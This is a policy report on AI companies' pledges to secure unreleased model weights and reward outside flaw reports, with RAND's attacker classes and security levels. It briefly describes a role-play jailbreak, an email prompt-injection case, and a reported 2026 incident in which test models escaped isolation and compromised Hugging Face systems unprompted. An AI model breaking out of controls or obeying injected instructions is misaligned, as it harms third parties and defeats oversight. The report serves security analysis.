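# AI developers' pledges to protect unreleased model weights and reward outside reports of flaws

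## What did AI developers promise?

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release their most powerful models. The third and fourth concern security. In the third, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from hackers and from misuse by insiders. In the fourth, they promised to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. Nine more companies signed during the following year, and governments later included shortened or altered versions of both promises in international documents. The signatories intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered much the same issues.

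### What weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition. The smallest unit of the network takes a few numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to other units. A large model has billions of weights. They start as random numbers, and training repeatedly makes small changes to them, using an enormous quantity of text or images, until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

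SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, described weights as components of a neural network that help determine how it processes data. "Help" understates their role, because the software that carries out the arithmetic is fairly short and similar across models, and nearly all the differences in what models have learned are in their weights.

A thief who has a copy of the weights, enough suitable computers and software for running that kind of network can therefore get the same answers as the developer, without having paid for the data, computing time or researchers. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy, and it cannot recover the stolen one. It also loses the controls it operates around the model, so it cannot see what people ask the stolen copy, close the account of someone who wants help with a weapon, or take the copy offline. The thief can remove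 safeguards inside the model by retraining it, which costs far less than training a new model from scratch. Security specialists call this unauthorised copying exfiltration.

WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) points to rival companies and foreign states as those who might try to steal unreleased model weights. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had both warned that adversaries such as China may try to steal leading companies' models. According to the White House adviser Anne Neuberger, the government had already briefed the leading labs on cybersecurity because of this threat.

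### The promise to protect weights

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the full text of the July commitments, contains both pledges. In commitment 3, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business" and specified what that involves.

AI developers promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it. In a large company, that excludes most of the staff, including most of the engineers. For example, someone who builds the chat website doesn't need access to the weights, even though the website depends on them.

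The companies also pledged to establish an insider threat detection programme. An insider is anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it, including employees, contractors and a cloud supplier's staff. Limits on access cannot stop people who already have it, so detection means watching for signs of misuse, such as an unusually large transfer of data. The companies said the programme should be consistent with the protection they give their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets.

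Finally, they promised to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". It matters that the promise covers work as well as storage, because the weights are most exposed when they are in use. A company could protect a stored, encrypted copy fairly well, but to run or study a model it has to load the weights into the memory of many machines, and its researchers need to do this all the time.

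The word "unreleased" in the pledge can be read in two ways. An unreleased model is ordinarily one that its developer has trained but not made available to the public, whether it is awaiting release or only the company's own staff use it. Unreleased *weights* can also include those of a public model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI sold access to in 2023 without letting customers download the weights. The heading of number 3, which refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", fits this wider reading. So does the White House's fact sheet for the second round of signatures, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in which officials called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and wrote that companies should release them only on purpose. On the wider reading, the duty lasts for as long as a company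 keeps the weights to itself, while on the narrower one it ends when the model launches, even though thieves would presumably still want the weights.

### The promise to reward outside reports

In their fourth commitment, the companies accepted that weaknesses may survive even thorough red-teaming, which is testing by people who act as attackers. They committed to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, or to add their AI systems to their existing bug bounties. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses under published rules. A contest usually runs for a limited time, and a prize usually pays for reaching a stated goal. Responsible disclosure, which many specialists now call coordinated disclosure, means that the finder tells the company privately and publishes only after those affected have had time to fix the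 problem.

In the full text of the pledge, the signatories promised some kind of reward for third parties who discover and report flaws. The September fact sheet was weaker: officials wrote of "facilitating" third-party discovery and reporting, which a company could do by providing an email address.

An AI system can have two kinds of weakness, security vulnerabilities and model flaws. A security vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. If a badly configured server lets one customer read another's conversations, that is a vulnerability, whether or not the product contains any AI. A model flaw is an unsafe or unintended behaviour of the model itself. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but do so when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. The user typed a request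 in the usual way, without breaking into anything, and the model gave an answer that its developer had tried to prevent.

Vulnerabilities and model flaws also need different repairs. Engineers can usually trace a vulnerability to a faulty line of code or a wrong setting and correct it. A model flaw arises from billions of weights acting together, so there is no single line to correct, and it may show up in one attempt out of ten. The developer has to retrain the model or add a filter around it, and a slightly reworded prompt may then bring the behaviour back. Some cases fit both categories. If an AI assistant reads a stranger's email, obeys an instruction hidden in it and sends the stranger private files, the model has misbehaved and someone has obtained data without authorisation.

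The July text gives "unsafe behaviors" as its example of a weakness, so the pledge clearly covers model flaws. But it also lets companies use an existing bug bounty, which makes it less clear that they must reward reports of those flaws. Companies had built those programmes for ordinary software, and WilmerHale gave their value in traditional cybersecurity as the reason for counting them. A company could add its chatbot to such a programme, continue paying only for software vulnerabilities, and argue that it had kept its promise. The wording does not clearly rule this out, although it would defeat much of the pledge's purpose.

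### Who signed, and for which models

The companies signed in three rounds. Ee and O'Brien list the seven that signed on 21 July 2023, and the White House named the eight that followed on 12 September. Apple was the only company in the third round, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

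| Round | Companies | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | More powerful than the current industry frontier |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | More powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
| July 2024 | Apple | The announcement did not specify |

Commitments 3 and 4 are worded identically in the July text and the September one, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, but the clause defining which models they apply to differs. In July the companies limited them to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, giving GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In September each company's commitments applied to generative models more powerful overall than its own best model.

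Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 100 on a general test of ability, a smaller developer's best model scores 60, and that developer has just trained a new one that scores 80. The September clause covers the new model because it outscores the developer's previous best. The July clause does not, because the new model scores below the strongest on the market, so the developer has promised nothing about protecting its weights or rewarding people who find its flaws. If a company signed the July text and never built a model stronger than the best on the market, neither security promise would ever apply. That is probably why the White House changed the clause for the second group of companies, several of which, including Adobe and Palantir, were not trying to build the world's most powerful general model.

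September's clause is wider than July's for most companies, but it could be narrower for a developer that holds a strong unreleased model. For example, a developer might already have an unreleased model that scores 120 and then train a cheaper one that scores 110, while the best released model from any company scores 100. July's examples are *released* models, so the cheaper model exceeds them and is covered. September's clause compares a new model with the most advanced one the company has *produced*. If that includes the unreleased model, the cheaper one is not covered, although it is stronger than anything the public can use.

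The White House also did not specify whether "current" meant as of July 2023 or at any given time. Under the first reading, any model that outperforms GPT-4 and its contemporaries is permanently in scope, and a great many models now do. Under the second, an unreleased model can fall out of scope when a rival launches a better one.

### What the wording leaves open

The companies gave details about job functions and insiders but named no standard of protection. "Robust" and "appropriately secure" have no fixed meaning, and the only benchmark is how the company treats its other secrets. A company that guards its trade secrets carelessly could guard its weights just as carelessly without breaking its pledge. The companies also did not state whom they meant to stop, though a disgruntled employee and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences.

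The companies also set no deadline. The White House announced that they were making the commitments immediately, but their promise to invest in safeguards did not specify when the safeguards had to work.

The companies also took on no duty to report on their progress with either pledge. In the sixth of the eight commitments, they agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering capabilities, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The list does not include the company's own security. This gap weakens the weights pledge more than the bounty pledge. Anyone can check whether a bounty exists, because outsiders have to know the rules before they can take part. The public cannot see how a company protects its weights, so without a report it has only the company's assurance.

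Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that the companies agreed to release weights only when they intend to, but did not explain how they would decide. Meta was already letting people download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. The pledge is about theft and leaks, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose does not break it.

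There were some reasons for loose wording, but they do not explain why the companies could not have named a date or agreed to report to the government in confidence. A company that described its defences in detail would help people trying to get past them, and firms as different as Adobe and Nvidia could hardly have shared one technical standard. The September text recognises that responsibilities differ with a company's role and with what each system can do. The White House also described the July commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

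### Later versions of the promises

Governments took up the wording within months. AGORA (2023), a database of AI policy documents, dates the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* to 30 October 2023. The code is guidance from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, and any organisation may endorse it, including universities and public bodies. Its sixth action repeats most of the weights pledge: a secure environment for storing and working with them, limited access, and an insider programme on a par with the protection of trade secrets. The governments added physical security and regular reviews of the security measures, and named algorithms, servers and datasets alongside weights. They dropped the comparison with a frontier or with a company's own best model, and addressed the code to developers of "the most advanced AI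 systems" in general.

The same process produced a much weaker version of the bounty pledge that sixteen companies made to the White House. Under the second action, the G7 governments only encourage organisations to consider helping outsiders report problems after deployment, and give bounties, contests and prizes as examples.

The governments promised to work on ways of monitoring the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, now runs a reporting framework for it. Participants fill in a questionnaire, which takes three to four hours and has seven sections, including one on risk management and information security. The framework partly makes up for the lack of a duty to report, but participation is voluntary.

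In May 2024 Britain and South Korea obtained new promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories and names the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code as forerunners. Nine of the sixteen had already signed at the White House. The other seven extended the promises to China (Zhipu.ai), France (Mistral AI), South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and added xAI, an American developer that had not joined the earlier rounds.

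*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as reproduced by AGORA (2024), restates both security pledges in a single sentence, as "current best practices" that the companies affirm. It keeps little more than the headings of the 2023 pledges. It omits the job functions, the detection programme, the secure environment, and the bounties and prizes, leaving a general promise to "incentivize" discovery and reporting by third parties.

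The Seoul text mentions weight protection again in its more demanding commitments on safety frameworks. Each company agreed to publish a framework, a policy that ties levels of model capability to the safeguards they require. In it the company must set thresholds of intolerable risk and explain how it will keep its models below them. The text lists "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as one way to do this. The strength of the protection should therefore depend on how dangerous the model is, an idea absent from the 2023 pledge. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to be open about how they carry them out, except where openness would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information. The deadline and the promise of openness don't apply to the promise about outside reports, which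 appears only in the list of best practices.

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI differently, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The hypothetical model that scores 80 would again not be covered, but one that scores exactly 100 would be, unlike under the July 2023 commitments.

Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also signed the Seoul text in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. That is the latest clear restatement of the two pledges by a group of developers. At a summit in New Delhi a year later, leading companies endorsed two core voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw summed them up as better understanding of how people use AI and evaluation across languages and contexts, according to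 ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), and neither concerns security. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell whether it covered weights.

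On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", though the White House announced no means of enforcement. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls in the quoted passages are for monitoring what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for keeping it from hacking into other systems. The 2023 pledges instead address the theft of model weights and flaws that outsiders might find.

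In form, though, the new accord includes things that the companies left out in 2023. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the signatories agreed to in December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Participation is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

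## How strong must protection of the weights be?

The companies did not specify in their 2023 pledge which attackers they would protect the weights against. The choice matters because stronger defences cost far more and slow down everyone who works with the model. The protection needed depends on who is likely to try to steal the weights and what they could do with them.

### What a thief would gain

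Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words).

Someone who steals an unreleased model escapes the developer's refusals and monitoring, and also gets the model's abilities early. Companies test a new model before release partly to find out what it can do. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, they can warn the people at risk before outsiders can use it. A theft in the weeks or months before release takes away that warning time.

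A case from December 2026 illustrates how much that time can matter. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, so the remedy is to switch to newer encryption methods based on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

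If someone had stolen one of those models that week, keeping the findings secret would have offered limited protection. The thief could have used the model to look for the same weaknesses months before even the two companies that knew about them had replaced their own encryption. The thief might also have needed expert cryptographers, since human researchers took part in the discoveries and the companies didn't explain how much of the work the models did.

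The size of the danger is also unclear. On 2 December three US federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies also pointed out that adversaries could make similar discoveries without stealing anything. If rivals are close behind, a theft would only bring the danger forward by some months.

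Stealing weights is different from distillation, in which someone sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. The original weights never leave the developer's systems. The new model has its own weights and imitates the original most closely on the kinds of question the distiller asked. The distiller also has to pay for the training and can learn only from answers that the developer's safeguards let through, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model, including abilities that the safeguards were holding back.

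Distillation differs from weight theft even more clearly for unreleased models, because outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query. A developer can look for distillation by checking for accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries, but this does not stop someone from copying a file off a server. RAND lists distillation among the ways to get at a model's weights, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of the weights from the model's answers. That makes sense as a list of every route to a model's abilities, but a company that discovers a distillation campaign has not necessarily lost any weights.

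### Who might try, and how

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With the experts' help, they defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than the groups behind them, because the same group may put little effort into one target and spend years on another.

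OC1 covers amateurs, both hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack targets at random. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort against whatever looks easy. OC3 includes well-known criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and a company's own disgruntled employees. These share a class because robust defences against each cost about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

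The researchers also collected 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

| Category | Number of vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability that the defender does not yet know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone planted in a security product |
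| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another copy of the weights with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the company builds into its own |
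| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods somewhere, though not necessarily against AI companies. Some need very little money. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device sells for $180. Heavy investment in security does not guarantee protection, as RAND illustrated with breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

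Experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation would be to use the vector successfully against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief nearer to the weights, even if reaching them takes further attacks. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and insiders may therefore have no defence against eight methods that a state could use.

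Scores for one operation understate the danger from attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A large state can make 20 attempts. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cited.

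The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers. They disagreed most about spies, physical break-ins and what the most capable states can do, where the stakes are highest. For AI-specific attacks, they mainly agreed that the answers were unknown.

### The five security levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in class OC3 and below. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND presented the measures as an estimate of the minimum and a starting point for security teams, not as a standard companies could claim to comply with.

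| Level | What it should stop | What it roughly requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Common commercial security products, multifactor authentication, basic limits on access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
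| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, extremely reliable suppliers or in-house production, eight independent layers |

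The promise of 2023 was vague, but it can be placed roughly within this scheme. SL2 includes bug bounties, which the companies promised separately. But it leaves out insiders, which RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider threat programme first appears at SL3. The companies promised the White House such a programme, so their pledge, taken seriously, implies something close to SL3. Nothing in the pledge points to SL4 or SL5.

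The number of layers rises because, from SL3 upwards, defenders have to assume the attacker has some access or ability they don't know about. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, two layers would let through one attempt in 100, four would let through one in 10,000 and eight one in 100 million. Real layers are rarely fully independent, because a bribed administrator or a flaw in shared software may defeat more than one of them.

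The demands on a company also rise steeply with each level. Up to SL2, it mostly has to apply existing good practice everywhere. At SL4, it can no longer trust general-purpose hardware or assurances about software at the most critical points, and it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running, so if a product fails, engineers may not be allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

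In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. It found that off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, that some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that aims at this level.

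Experts disagreed about whether the highest levels would achieve their purpose. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens. Citing SL4 or SL5 as a measured strength, like the rating of a safe, therefore overstates the scheme's precision.

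### What attackers have done so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, stated that no theft of a leading developer's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. None seems to have been confirmed in the year since.

RAND counted one definite and one debatable case of a leading model's weights leaking permanently, and cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to selected outsiders and someone passed them on, so nobody had to break in.

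The best-known intrusion by an outsider took place at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker took details of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

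If they were right about the hacker, someone far less capable than a state obtained valuable secrets from a leading AI company. But the forum was probably an easier target than the weights. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file that a company can keep in a few places. Knowledge of how to build models is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an insider can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how well OpenAI guarded the weights.

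An incident in 2026 came closer to the systems that matter. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's own models got past the controls that should have isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Companies had mostly planned for human attackers. A barrier that fails against software agents inside a company may also fail against an outsider using similar agents.

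The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. Most intrusions by the more advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many national security specialists told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that notices a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a spy agency would have no reason to reveal that it had stolen a model. Criminals might be more likely to sell or publish one, so the lack of confirmed thefts is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states.

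### What the safety frameworks promise

In Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that tie protection to what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve published frameworks. All but the one from the South Korean company Naver include measures to secure weights, but they differ greatly in how clearly they identify the attacker.

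Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as reviewed by the blog AI Lab Watch, directly used RAND's security levels. It recommended raising protection from about SL2 to about SL4 as models became more dangerous, with SL4 for models that can do AI research with essentially no human involvement and SL3 for models slightly less capable. The company repeatedly stressed that these were recommendations.

Anthropic used to promise more unilaterally than it does now. Its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop most attackers, but it excluded state programmes that single out the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process weights. AI Lab Watch especially criticised the exception for insiders, because an outsider who hacks an employee's account can do whatever that employee can. That exception also means ASL-3 falls short of a full SL3 as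 RAND defines it. The next standard, ASL-4, was meant to protect the weights against states.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of that kind, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but its own promise is still at least ASL-3.

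The policy treats the automation of AI research similarly. The threshold is reached when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic again recommends SL4 for all developers. Its own commitments are to conduct ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems check for threats. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put the required measures in place, though it did not lower any existing protection.

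OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" ones create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires security controls for High models during development, and it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models whether or not it plans to release them. But OpenAI did not specify which attackers the controls should stop, and it postponed setting a security standard for Critical models. AI Lab Watch thought the High controls sounded like SL2 or slightly better. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, it is impossible to work out a level of security from such general principles.

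This gap soon mattered in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing security risks.

The 2025 frameworks of Microsoft, Meta and xAI covered this more briefly. Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders, which nearly matches RAND's description of OC3. A model counts as high-risk if, for instance, it gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help in making a known weapon of mass destruction. Meta promised to restrict access to high-risk models and protect them from hacking, but did not specify which attackers it meant. If a model reached the critical level, Meta would stop development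 and protect the weights as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers.

| Developer and date of framework | Capability of the model | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3: most attackers, but not states that target the company |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces scarce weapons experts, or automates AI research | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
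| Google DeepMind, 2025 | From dangerous misuse to fully automated AI research | About SL2 to SL4, as recommendations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Security controls, no attacker named |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, about SL3 |
| Meta, 2025 | High risk | Restricted access, no attacker named |
| xAI, 2025 | No separate security threshold | Motivated non-state attackers |

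None of these frameworks names SL5 for any capability.

### Should one developer adopt SL5 alone?

AI Lab Watch called plans for SL3 or SL4 "very inadequate" in light of the companies' own forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, yet the company did not seem on course to keep states away from its weights by then. The blog's main concern was AI that speeds up AI research, such as a model as useful to its developer as making every employee ten times faster. It estimates that such a model would roughly triple the overall pace of progress. If others can steal the model as soon as it exists, its developer can't spend much time making it safe, because the thieves could use that time to overtake the developer.

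Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation also seems to set security one level too low for its own aim. For models that automate research, it wants developers to show that theft would not significantly help even users backed by top-tier states, and it recommends about SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop the *standard* operations of such states. A model that could replace the entire research staff of a leading AI company would surely be one of the few targets to which a state gives top priority, and operations against those targets belong to OC5. Anthropic adds that the level should depend on the strongest attackers who have not joined a credible safety regime. SL4 might be enough if all the major powers had joined one, but otherwise it is hard to see how SL4 would meet Anthropic's aim.

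The companies do not really dispute that stronger security would be safer, but they argue that adopting SL5 alone would slow a developer's work and let less careful rivals overtake it. Anthropic wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind and OpenAI expressed similar reservations in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announced the change, did not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stayed more careful than the rival.

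This argument is strong if the leading developers have equally capable models. If only one of two such companies reaches SL5, a state will steal the other's weights, and the world is hardly any safer. The argument is much weaker if one company is ahead, because nobody else has weights with the same abilities. Protecting the leader's weights then makes a difference even if every rival is careless.

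The leader still has to weigh the slower pace against the risk of theft. Suppose it is six months ahead and SL5 slows its progress by 20 per cent. It then loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 30 months, or after 12 if SL5 halves the leader's speed. A successful theft would wipe out the lead over the thief almost at once. The case for acting alone therefore depends on how large the lead is, how likely a theft is and how much SL5 slows research. The last is poorly known, and AI Lab Watch admitted to relying on impressions from conversations with security specialists.

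Anthropic treats a clear lead as a special case. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its objection is therefore to bearing the burden alone in a close race. Much depends on the company's own judgement of how close the race is.

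Fear of falling behind is also a poor reason not to prepare for SL5, because preparation costs money but need not slow researchers down much until the company starts operating at that level. AI Lab Watch thought that reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so it urged developers to do the slow groundwork early and switch to full SL5 only when the danger justified it. Anthropic's planned research into unusually strong security fits this approach, although the company promised only to explore such measures, not to install them.

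Companies have recently shown that they can make some sacrifices unilaterally. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei was ready to wait longer. Constantin reported that OpenAI accepted an overhead of about 20 per cent in computing power for new monitoring. Neither step was mainly meant to prevent the theft of weights, and SL5 would probably require far greater sacrifices, but both steps weaken the argument that any unilateral sacrifice is fatal in this market.

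The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that if Anthropic's recommendations are what it takes to keep everyone safe, then a company that does less is by definition not doing enough, and Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to meet them. Still, the two lists have some merit. AI Lab Watch had asked companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, so that everyone could see the difference, and Anthropic now does roughly that.

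Even companies that wanted to move to SL5 together would find it hard to trust one another, because they cannot see how well rivals protect their weights and have no easy way to prove their own level of protection. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, which have faced the same problem, and identified four things that make compliance work: capable institutions, defined requirements, verification and enforcement. The voluntary frameworks provide some of the requirements and very little of the rest. In October 2026 OpenAI asked governments to require frontier developers, and the services that host their models, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but only if it specified a level of protection and also applied to the rivals, at home and abroad, that the companies are afraid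 of losing to.

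## Which controls stop weights from being copied out?

To reach a given level of security, a developer needs controls at each place where someone could copy the weights. Even an unreleased model has many such places, because people inside the company train it, test it and often use it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

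### Where someone could take a copy

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips. Each chip usually holds only part of the model, so a thief who reads one chip's memory gets a fragment. But the training software regularly saves the whole model as a checkpoint, so that a broken machine doesn't waste weeks of work. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

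Developers store the checkpoints, often in a commercial cloud. Any person or program with permission to read the files can copy them, perhaps to another storage account in the same cloud. Such a transfer is quick and need not use the company's own internet connection. Researchers later load the stored weights onto other clusters to train the model further, measure its abilities and test its safeguards. More people probably have a legitimate reason to handle the weights at this stage than at any other.

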